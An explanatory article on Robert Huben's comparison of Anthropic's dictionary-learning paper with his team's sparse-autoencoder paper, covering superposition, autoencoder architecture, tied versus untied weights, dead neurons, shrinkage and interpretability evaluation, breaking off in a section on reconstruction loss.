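# Robert Huben's comparison of Anthropic's dictionary learning with the sparse autoencoders of Cunningham, Huben and colleagues

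## The post, the two papers and the method they share

Robert Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) is a short technical post about two papers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. Both papers came out in autumn 2023 and reported that a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder can split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Huben co-authored the earlier paper. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote the other and published it on 4 October. Huben posted his comparison on 7 October on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, where researchers discuss AI safety.

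Huben expected readers to have noticed how alike the papers were. He wanted to set out what the teams had done similarly and differently, and "perhaps to lay the groundwork for a future synthesis approach". The body of the post is close to a checklist. It covers the part of the language model each team studied, the models themselves, the design and training of the autoencoders, and how each team judged its results. Huben believed that both teams were pleasantly surprised to find the other working on similar lines, which he described as "serving as a form of replication". He mentioned this only briefly and drew no lessons from it for the field.

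Huben warned that his list might be incomplete and that he might have misrepresented some of Anthropic's work, including by omission, because he had not given Anthropic a chance to comment. Two of his co-authors, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart, read a draft. He was less sure that he had fully captured how Anthropic checked its success than he was about the rest. Since the post gives one team's reading of another team's work, its details need checking against both papers.

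*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported the work of Huben's team: Hoagy Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs, Huben and Lee Sharkey. The affiliations on the paper include EleutherAI, an open research group, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team worked with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models that anyone can download. Their main claim was that the features their autoencoders found were easier to interpret, by an automated measure, than the directions other methods pick out. They also claimed to locate the causes of one behaviour more narrowly than earlier methods could. The behaviour was completing sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name.

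The team announced the paper on 21 September 2023, according to LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of forum posts on the method. The paper is cited under two names because the order of authors changed. The 2023 preprint lists Cunningham first and Huben fourth. The version in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), has the same title but lists Huben first and Riggs as "Logan Smith".

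Anthropic's paper has 24 authors and is much longer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a deliberately tiny one-layer language model with 512 neurons and decomposed their activity into sets of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of their detailed analysis concerns one set of 4,096. The claim they called most important is that dictionary learning can extract features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", meaning that a feature is much more likely than a neuron to respond to only one thing.

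### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes vectors (lists of numbers) at many points in the network, and these vectors are called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Part of each layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which passes the token's vector through a set of simple units called neurons and adds the result to the stream. The residual stream therefore holds what the model has accumulated about a token so far, while the MLP layer shows what one component contributes. Huben's team worked mainly on the residual stream, and Anthropic's on the MLP layer.

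Trying to understand such a model by working out what makes each neuron respond mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. An observer therefore learns very little from knowing that one of these neurons is active. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also cite a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

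*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation that both teams adopted. In this explanation, each property the model tracks, such as "this text is in Arabic", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this extra room to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because an active feature looks like slight activity in every feature whose direction is partly aligned with it. A neuron is polysemantic because its axis is partly aligned with several feature directions at once.

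Whether fitting in extra features is worth the interference depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. Features that are almost never active together almost never interfere. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles, but when they were mostly zero, it represented more of them, with some interference. A version without a nonlinear step at the end never did this, however sparse the features were. This implies that rare features are the most likely to share space, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds that frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. These experiments used toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues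 called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

### Why sparsity makes the features recoverable

If a model has packed many features into few dimensions, getting them back out looks impossible. It means working out a long list of numbers from a short one, and in general many long lists fit. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem, and the way out of it, with colours. Take two dimensions and three features, red, green and blue, whose directions are arrows of length one set 120 degrees apart:

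red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A dark red, with 1/3 of red and no green or blue, gives the vector (1/3, 0). A pale salmon, with 1 of red and 2/3 each of green and blue, gives (1 − 1/3 − 1/3, 0), which is also (1/3, 0). We can't tell the two colours apart from the vector alone, because the three arrows add up to zero, so adding the same amount of all three colours doesn't change the vector. If we allow at most two colours, in amounts that are never negative, every vector in the plane has exactly one permitted reading. The vector (1/3, 0) must then mean dark red, because salmon uses three colours. However, the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white.

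Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove a result for larger spaces, where each feature is either on or off. Given n well-spread directions in d dimensions, one simple calculation identifies the active features with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is no more than about d/log n. Their theorems assume the directions are known, but in a language model nobody knows them. Dictionary learning means finding a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt as a sum of a few of them, and both teams set out to do this. Anthropic's paper has "dictionary learning" in its title, and the other paper has "sparse autoencoders", which are one way of doing dictionary learning.

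Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful classic methods, which search for the best combination of directions for each activation separately, but gave two reasons for settling on the autoencoder. First, it can handle very large datasets. Second, the classic methods might be too strong, recovering features that the language model itself cannot extract from the activation. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at disentangling features as the model is.

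### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and save its activations at one chosen point. These unlabeled vectors are the training data. The autoencoder takes in an activation x, passes it through a hidden layer with one unit for each feature it may learn, and is trained to output x again.

The encoder detects features in the activation. For each feature, it multiplies the activation by a learned list of weights, adds up the products, and adds a learned constant called a bias. The total is high when the activation points in the direction the feature detects. A function called ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The results, f, are the feature activations, most of which should be zero. A slightly negative bias helps by pushing faint signals from interference below zero, where ReLU removes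 them.

The decoder does the rebuilding. Each feature has a direction of its own, and the decoder adds these directions together, each multiplied by its feature's activation. With E for the encoder's weights, b for the bias and D for the table of feature directions, the whole calculation is:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

where x̂ is the reconstruction. Anthropic's version has some extra bias terms. Training adjusts the weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

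loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose. This second term penalizes activity, so a feature stays at zero unless activating it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

The three colours illustrate how the two terms of the loss work. Suppose the autoencoder already has the right directions, detects each colour with the same arrow it uses to rebuild it, and has zero bias. Given the vector (1/3, 0), the encoder computes 1/3 for red and −1/6 each for green and blue. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, the decoder returns 1/3 of the red arrow, and the reconstruction is perfect. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03. An encoder that gave the salmon reading of 1,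 2/3 and 2/3 would also reconstruct the vector perfectly, but its activations sum to 7/3, so its loss would be about 0.23. The reconstruction error is zero for both readings, so the sparse one has the lower loss only because of the penalty.

Mixtures are harder for the encoder. One unit of red and one of green make the vector (1/2, √3/2), for which the encoder computes 1/2, 1/2 and −1. It identifies the right two colours but gives only half the amount of each, because red and green point partly away from each other and so weaken each other's signal. The reconstruction is therefore half as large as it should be. Different encoder weights could fix this particular mixture, but no choice of weights gives the exact amounts for every mixture of one or two colours. This limitation comes from replacing a search with a single quick calculation, and it is why Bricken and colleagues describe their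 encoder as an approximation to the stronger methods.

The penalty also makes sparse autoencoders of this design underestimate the size of the features they find. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, gives a simple example in which an autoencoder with one feature has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess. The best guess is 3/2, because a higher guess adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error. Similarly, for the dark red above, with λ at 0.1, the best amount of red is about 0.28 instead of 1/3. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe later designs that separate choosing features from estimating their size.

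A low loss does not prove that the features are the ones the language model uses. Cunningham and colleagues point to theory and to experiments on artificial data in which this kind of training recovers the true directions. Unlike artificial data, a language model provides no true directions to compare against, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of a real underlying structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues also found that as they raised the coefficient, sparsity increased and accuracy fell along a smooth curve, with no kink to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

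### What Huben found in common

Huben notes that both teams used a loss with a reconstruction term and a sparsity term, a single hidden layer wider than the input, and ReLU on that layer. He adds that both followed the approach in an interim report that Sharkey and two colleagues posted in December 2022.

His description matches the papers, with small qualifications. The losses have the same form, but Anthropic averages the squared error over the vector's entries and sums the penalty over the features. Cunningham and colleagues write both as sums, so the teams' coefficients are on different scales. The hidden layer was twice as wide as the input in Cunningham and colleagues' main interpretability results, and eight times as wide in the dictionary that Anthropic studied most closely. Each team also trained some autoencoders that were no wider than the input.

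Both teams also fixed the length of every feature direction at one, which Huben could have added as a fourth point. Without that rule, the autoencoder could double the length of a direction and halve the matching activation, which would halve the penalty on that activation without changing the reconstruction.

In June 2024, after Anthropic had applied the method to a much larger model, Huben wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the architecture seemed "almost identical" to the one both teams had used eight months earlier.

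## Differences in what was decomposed and how the autoencoders were built

The two teams shared a design but made most of the remaining choices differently. The table gives the main differences that Huben lists in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, with details added from the papers. With tied weights, an autoencoder uses the same vector to detect a feature and to write it back. A dead neuron is a hidden unit of the autoencoder that never activates.

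| | Huben's team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) | MLP layer (512 neurons) |
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Custom model with 1 layer |
| Parameters outside the word embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
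| Training examples for the autoencoder | About 10 million | About 8 billion |
| Dead neurons | No treatment | Resampling during training |

### The language models and their activations

Huben thought Anthropic had trained its language model specially for the study, and he was right. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies that differed only in their random starting point. They gave no parameter count, so Huben estimated one. The model's residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP layer has 512 neurons. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, normally has four 128 × 128 tables of weights, and the MLP layer has two of 128 × 512:

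4 × 128² + 2 × 128 × 512 = 65,536 + 131,072 = 196,608

This matches Huben's figure of about 200,000. The remaining parameters turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end. Huben assumed a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a separate table for each of these steps, which adds 2 × 50,000 × 128, or 12.8 million, and brings the total to about 13 million. If the model used one table for both, the total would be 6.6 million. The 200,000 figure doesn't depend on either assumption, and Huben considered it more relevant. Without the parameters for these two steps, Pythia-70M is almost 100 times as large as Anthropic's model, and Pythia-410M is about 1,500 times as large.

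The activations also differ in kind. Huben pointed out that MLP activations have just passed through a ReLU, so they skew positive, while the residual stream is potentially almost linear. He found it encouraging that the method seemed to work on both, and added that Riggs had also applied it successfully to attention outputs.

Huben's team was more guarded about MLP layers, where it reported "mixed success". It still found many features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score, which left fewer usable features than neurons when the aim was to find more. The early layers were an exception, but the team concluded that in intermediate layers its training method could not reliably learn a dictionary with more features than neurons.

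Anthropic's success with an MLP layer doesn't contradict this. Its one-layer model has only an early layer, and Anthropic also used untied weights, resampling and far more data. Because the papers differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

Anthropic later moved to the residual stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so the autoencoder takes less compute to train and run. They also expected this choice to reduce the problem of cross-layer superposition, where a model spreads a feature over several layers so that no single MLP layer contains all of it. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

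### The amount of training data

Huben's figure of 10 million tokens for his own team is a simplification. The appendix to the team's paper gives a range of 5 to 50 million activation vectors, with one to three passes through the data. Anthropic trained on 8,192 vectors at a time for a million steps without repeating any, so it used between 160 and 1,600 times as many different examples. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features "sharper" and easier to interpret, though they described this as a subjective impression.

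Later figures for training data mostly fall between the two. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, suggests a default of 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, or about 400 to 800 million vectors in total. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used 50 million tokens for their main experiments and 500 million for a larger check.

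### One bias or two

Huben's team computed

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Eᵀf

where Eᵀ is the encoder's own table of weights, turned on its side to serve as the decoder. Anthropic subtracted a learned vector c from the activation before encoding it, and added the same vector back at the end:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Huben described this as one bias on the encoder and another on the decoder, which looks different but is equivalent. Multiplying out the bracket gives Ex + (b − Ec). The part in brackets doesn't depend on x, so we can call it b′ and write

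f = ReLU(Ex + b′)

x̂ = Df + c

Conversely, for any b′ and c, setting b = b′ + Ec recovers Anthropic's version, so the two forms can represent exactly the same autoencoders.

The substantive difference is the bias c added at the end. Without it, an autoencoder has to use features to represent any constant offset the activations share. Bricken and colleagues found that the autoencoder failed on artificial data with such an offset unless they included the bias at both the input and the output.

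Equivalent formulas can still train differently. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Templeton and two colleagues found that some features in their earlier autoencoders had nearly identical encoder vectors, and they traced this to the subtraction of c. Some neurons in the language model are weakly active on all text, so subtracting c gave the encoder a steady nonzero input from each of them. The encoder could create a second negative bias by putting weight on these inputs. Features that had not learned a useful direction ended up with almost all their weight on these inputs.

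Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped the subtraction and kept two separate biases, the same form that Huben's post uses. Other groups kept the subtraction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) includes it in the formula for TopK autoencoders, a later design discussed below.

### Tied or untied weights

Both teams were following *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report by Sharkey and two colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture. The report's autoencoder had separate encoder and decoder weights, which Anthropic's team kept and Huben's team did not.

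Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying the weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same, or nearly the same, as the one that defines it. Tying also halves the memory the autoencoder needs and makes clear which direction to interpret. They found that it did not reduce performance on the residual stream but did on some MLP layers, where separate weights kept more features alive.

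Bricken and colleagues found that their encoder vectors differed from their decoder vectors. For example, three of their features responded to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. These features had similar decoder directions, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart, which helped keep each feature from responding to the others' signals.

A small example shows how the tilt helps. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. With tied weights, an activation that contains only B at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.6 for A. A bias of −0.6 removes the false reading, but it also lowers the reading for a real A at strength 1 from 1 to 0.4. The bias doesn't remove stronger false readings completely either. B at strength 2 produces a reading of 1.2 for A, and 0.6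 remains after the bias.

Untied weights allow the encoder to use (1, −0.75) for A and (0, 1.25) for B:

A's encoder on A: 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1

A's encoder on B: 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0

B's encoder on A: 0 × 1 + 1.25 × 0 = 0

B's encoder on B: 0 × 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

Tilting the encoder vectors removes the false readings, keeps the true ones at full size, and makes a bias unnecessary. It removes the interference completely only because there are two features in two dimensions. With thousands of features in 512 dimensions, an encoder vector can't be at right angles to all the other features, so tilting reduces the interference without removing it.

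A reader of Huben's post asked whether tied or untied weights were better, and two of the paper's authors replied. Ewart wasn't convinced by his own team's choice of tied weights. He thought Cunningham favoured them because they resemble the way an MLP layer would pick out a feature, with a single multiplication by its direction. Ewart pointed out that untied weights let the encoder take the signal along A and subtract the signal along B, which could remove noise if A and B never occur together but their directions overlap. The encoder (1, −0.75) does this subtraction, since it equals about 1.56 times A's direction minus 0.94 times B's.

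Huben agreed with Ewart but mostly gave reasons for tying the weights, though he noted that he had not worked on the training. He would have liked to choose whichever option gave more interpretable features, but he didn't think the available measures were reliable enough to show which one did. Tied weights are easier to explain, because the autoencoder detects that an activation lies far along a direction and adds back that same direction.

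Huben thought tied weights also make more sense of ablation, which means removing a feature from an activation to see what changes. Suppose the encoder detects a feature along a unit vector X with a strength of 5. If we subtract 5X from the activation and encode it again, the reading falls to 0. With tied weights, the reconstruction also loses 5X, and any other change comes from interference among the remaining features. With untied weights, the decoder writes the feature along some other direction Y, so the reconstruction loses 5Y instead, a mismatch of 5X − 5Y.

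This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that we subtract the encoder's direction, whereas Bricken and colleagues subtracted the decoder's. The new reading is then 5 × (1 − X·Y), where X·Y is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. This is zero whenever X·Y = 1, which is true of both pairs of untied vectors in the example, so a clean ablation doesn't require the two directions to be the same.

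In a comment published with Anthropic's paper, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, gave evidence against tying the encoder and decoder weights. In his own replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The example above gives 0.8, so the angle between the two vectors was typically much wider in his replication. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured an average of about 0.8 in public autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama-3.1-8B.

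These figures show that the two vectors diverge during training. Nanda took this to mean that they do different jobs and should stay untied, but untying them does not always help. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* examines a failure in which the unit for a general feature stops firing when a second feature occurs with it. Suppose feature S, with direction (0, 1), only ever occurs together with the more general G, with direction (1, 0). An untied autoencoder can detect G with (1, −1), which gives 1 for G alone and 0 for G and S together. A second unit then reconstructs the combination. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty for the combination falls from 2 to about 1.4 because one unit is active instead of two. However, the unit for G now misses every case that includes S. Tied weights prevent this, since a detector pointing along (1, 0) gives 1 in both cases. An untied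 encoder can therefore miss a feature that is present, because of the same freedom that lets it ignore similar features.

Untied weights still became the norm. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats independent encoder and decoder weights as the standard design, though it ties them in its own version, which is designed to store fewer parameters. Many recipes, including Anthropic's from 2024 and one in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), start with the encoder and decoder weights matched and let them diverge during training.

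Brzozowski and Chung tested tying on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features. Tying reduced the number of dead features but made reconstruction worse. This qualifies Cunningham and colleagues' finding that tying did no harm on the residual stream, though their dictionaries were smaller. Brzozowski and Chung proposed a compromise that requires only X·Y = 1 for every feature, the same condition that makes ablation clean. They derived it differently, by observing that a feature can reconstruct its own direction perfectly only if the product is one. In their tests, the compromise improved reconstruction and increased the number of live features.

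### Dead neurons and resampling

A neuron is dead if its ReLU outputs zero on every example. It can't recover by itself, because training adjusts weights according to how a small change in them would affect the loss, and small changes to a dead neuron's weights have no effect. The neuron takes up space in the dictionary without representing anything. Huben noted that both teams had dead neurons, but only Anthropic did something about them.

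Anthropic dealt with dead neurons by restarting them on examples where the autoencoder had a high loss. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, the researchers looked for neurons that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million examples. They computed the loss on 819,200 activations and sampled one activation for each dead neuron, with probability proportional to the square of the activation's loss. They rescaled this activation to length one and used it as the neuron's new decoder direction. They gave the neuron's encoder vector the same direction, but a fifth of the average length of the live neurons' encoder vectors, and set its bias to zero, so that the neuron would at first fire only weakly and have little effect on the others.

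This resampling worked better than doing nothing or restarting the neurons at random, although it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training fail. In the dictionary of 4,096 features that Anthropic studied most closely, 168 were still dead at the end, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, from further analysis.

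By April 2024 Anthropic had stopped resampling, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training without it. In the change its researchers considered most important, they stopped fixing the length of every decoder direction at one and instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Lengthening a direction to shrink its activation therefore doesn't reduce the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that another design, trained with a penalty of this kind, didn't need resampling either.

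Dead features returned in larger dictionaries. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of 1 million features were dead, 35% of 4 million, and 65% of 34 million. They counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire over 10 million tokens, compared with 100 million in 2023, so some of these features may only have been very rare. The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* adds a small penalty on features that don't fire, so that training can revive them. It also sets the initial biases so that every feature starts out firing at a chosen rate. Brzozowski and Chung still found that about 20% of features were dead in standard autoencoders with about 4,000 features, and almost none with their own method.

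### The flaw in the shared loss

The penalty in both losses pushes feature activations below the values that give the best reconstruction. In Conmy's example, the loss (x − 2)² + x is lowest at x = 1.5, although only x = 2 gives a perfect reconstruction.

For a lone feature of true size a, the loss is lowest when the feature is reconstructed at a − λ/2, where λ is the penalty coefficient, or at zero if that is negative. The reduction is the same for weak and strong features, so weak ones lose a larger share of their strength. With λ at 1, a feature of size 2 loses a quarter of its strength, while one of size 10 loses a twentieth.

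Researchers call this effect shrinkage or feature suppression. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, linked it to autoencoders' failure to reconstruct activations perfectly. One of its examples came from the paper Sharkey had written with Cunningham, Huben and colleagues, in which replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. To counter the effect, Wright and Sharkey retrained some of the autoencoder's weights afterwards without the penalty.

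Other designs avoid shrinkage during training. The gated autoencoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses one calculation to determine which features are active and another to estimate how strongly, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. Its reconstructions showed almost no shrinkage, while those of standard autoencoders shrank more as the penalty coefficient rose. The TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

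The same paper tests directly for shrinkage by keeping the selected features and their directions fixed and searching for the sizes that give the best reconstruction. The sizes tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones. Correcting them closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which suggests that the ReLU autoencoders were also selecting worse features. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test, the best sizes for the autoencoder with the old penalty were almost a quarter larger on average, and using them closed 91% of its reconstruction gap.

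*Jumping Ahead* replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets readings at or below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In the earlier example with tied weights, a threshold of 0.6 would remove the false reading of 0.6 and leave the true one at 1, whereas the bias reduced it to 0.4.

Anthropic took longer to find a solution. In February 2024 its researchers reported on a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which gives the autoencoder little incentive to shrink them. It gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy, but the features were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of tokens. The researchers put the idea aside, and in April they still listed shrinkage as something to improve. The January 2025 recipe combined a penalty of this type with JumpReLU. By then, Anthropic had replaced both the activation function and the sparsity penalty that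 the two teams had shared in 2023.

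## How each team judged that its features were interpretable

Neither team had true features to check its results against, so both had to rely on indirect evidence. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, found none satisfactory, and combined several imperfect ones. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben lists four kinds of evidence that both papers offered: inspection by hand, automated scores, example features that follow a simple description, and the effect of editing a feature on the model's predictions.

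Huben's list leaves out some of the most informative results, including both teams' measurements of how much the reconstructions lose, his own team's comparison with older methods, the blinded scoring behind Anthropic's inspection, and Anthropic's control experiment on a model with shuffled weights.

### Inspection by hand

Huben's team studied a few selected features closely. Anthropic also scored a random sample. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if we see only its strongest activations.

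Jermyn scored features and neurons out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it matched the tokens the feature made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. These scores come from one rater on the team that built the method, so we can't tell how far another person would have agreed. Features fitted their interpretations less well at weak activations than at strong ones.

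### Automated scores

Both teams adapted a procedure from OpenAI. A language model reads passages marked with a feature's activations and writes a short description of what the feature responds to. A model then uses only that description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description didn't help.

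According to the appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of features and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations. Scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and OpenAI's public interface supplied these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Huben wrote that his team used GPT-3.5, which omits GPT-4's role.

The team compared the interpretability scores of 150 features from each residual-stream layer of Pythia-70M with those of 150 directions from each of four alternatives. Two alternatives were the individual entries of the residual-stream vector (its nearest equivalent to neurons) and random directions. The others were principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. The autoencoder's features scored far higher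 in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues suggested that either the autoencoders or the scoring might work less well in later layers. Features there may be more complex, and their effects on the output may explain them better than the text that activates them, but GPT-4 was given only that text. Even in an early layer, the scores varied widely. Among the first five features of layer 1, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

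Anthropic used Claude 2 for both steps and also found that features scored much better than neurons. We can't use the scores to decide which team had the better features, because the teams studied different language models and different parts of them, and used different models to write and test the descriptions. Anthropic also used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values, instead of the Pearson correlation in OpenAI's procedure, though its results were almost the same with either.

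The choice of test passages matters more. Cunningham and colleagues used five passages that activated the feature strongly and five random ones. Bricken and colleagues objected to this kind of mixture because a sparse feature doesn't activate on most random text, so the test mainly measures whether the model can tell strong activations from zero. Their own test included passages from every level of activation, which makes the task harder.

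Each team also scored its features on examples closer to ordinary text. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random passages, scores fell considerably, but their features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their examples to match how often each feature activates, many features scored close to zero. Almost all the weight was then on text where the feature was inactive, so a few wrong predictions that it would activate could give a good description a low score.

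### Example features and the effect of editing them

Huben's team illustrated its results with a feature that responds mainly to apostrophes. The feature's strongest activations are nearly all on apostrophes, and its weaker ones include similar punctuation. It doesn't respond to every apostrophe, since other features cover those in words such as "I'll" and "don't". When the researchers removed the feature from the residual stream, the model's prediction of "s" fell most. This token follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives.

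Anthropic's main example is a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Arabic share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic text, such as certain uses of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead.

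Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

These editing experiments provide evidence that the model uses the features, which activating examples can't provide. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model ignores. Removing such a feature would not change the model's predictions in a sensible way.

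Neither example shows what a typical feature is like. Bricken and colleagues say they picked theirs because it was easy to analyse, and the token counts that Cunningham and colleagues used work only for features that respond to a few different tokens.

### Tests that only one team ran

Huben's team tested whether a small number of features could account for one behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should predict "Bob". If "Vanessa" replaces "Bob" in the first sentence, it should predict "Vanessa". The researchers ran the model on both versions and copied selected feature activations from the Vanessa version into the Bob version:

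x′ = x + Σ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

Here x is the residual-stream vector for a token in the Bob version, fⱼ and f′ⱼ are the activations of feature j in the Bob and Vanessa versions, and dⱼ is the feature's direction. The sum covers only the selected features. The formula adds a difference to the original vector, so it keeps whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

The researchers then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version as they copied more features. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed to copy fewer features than PCA components to get equally close, and they changed the vector less. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the sparsest dictionaries reconstructed less of the activation, so even copying many features left the predictions further from the target.

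A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally works this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changes the answer by activating a dormant pathway.

The team also traced connections between features in different layers. They started from a final-layer feature that predicts closing parentheses, removed each feature in the previous layer, and ranked those features by how much each removal weakened the parenthesis feature. Repeating this for earlier layers produced a tree of features that they could label.

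Anthropic's one-layer model had no earlier MLP layer to trace, but the company's researchers found features that influence one another through the text the model writes. One feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on underscores and makes capitals more likely. Together they help the model write names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

Anthropic also checked that its features weren't just copies of individual neurons. The neuron whose activity best matched the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second automated test, Claude read a feature's description and judged whether each of 100 tokens would plausibly come next. Half were tokens that the feature promotes and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

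### How much the reconstructions lose

A dictionary can contain clear features and still miss much of what the model does. Both teams measured this by replacing activations with their reconstructions and running the rest of the model. Anthropic compared the damage with that of removing the MLP layer's output altogether:

share recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the layer − original loss)

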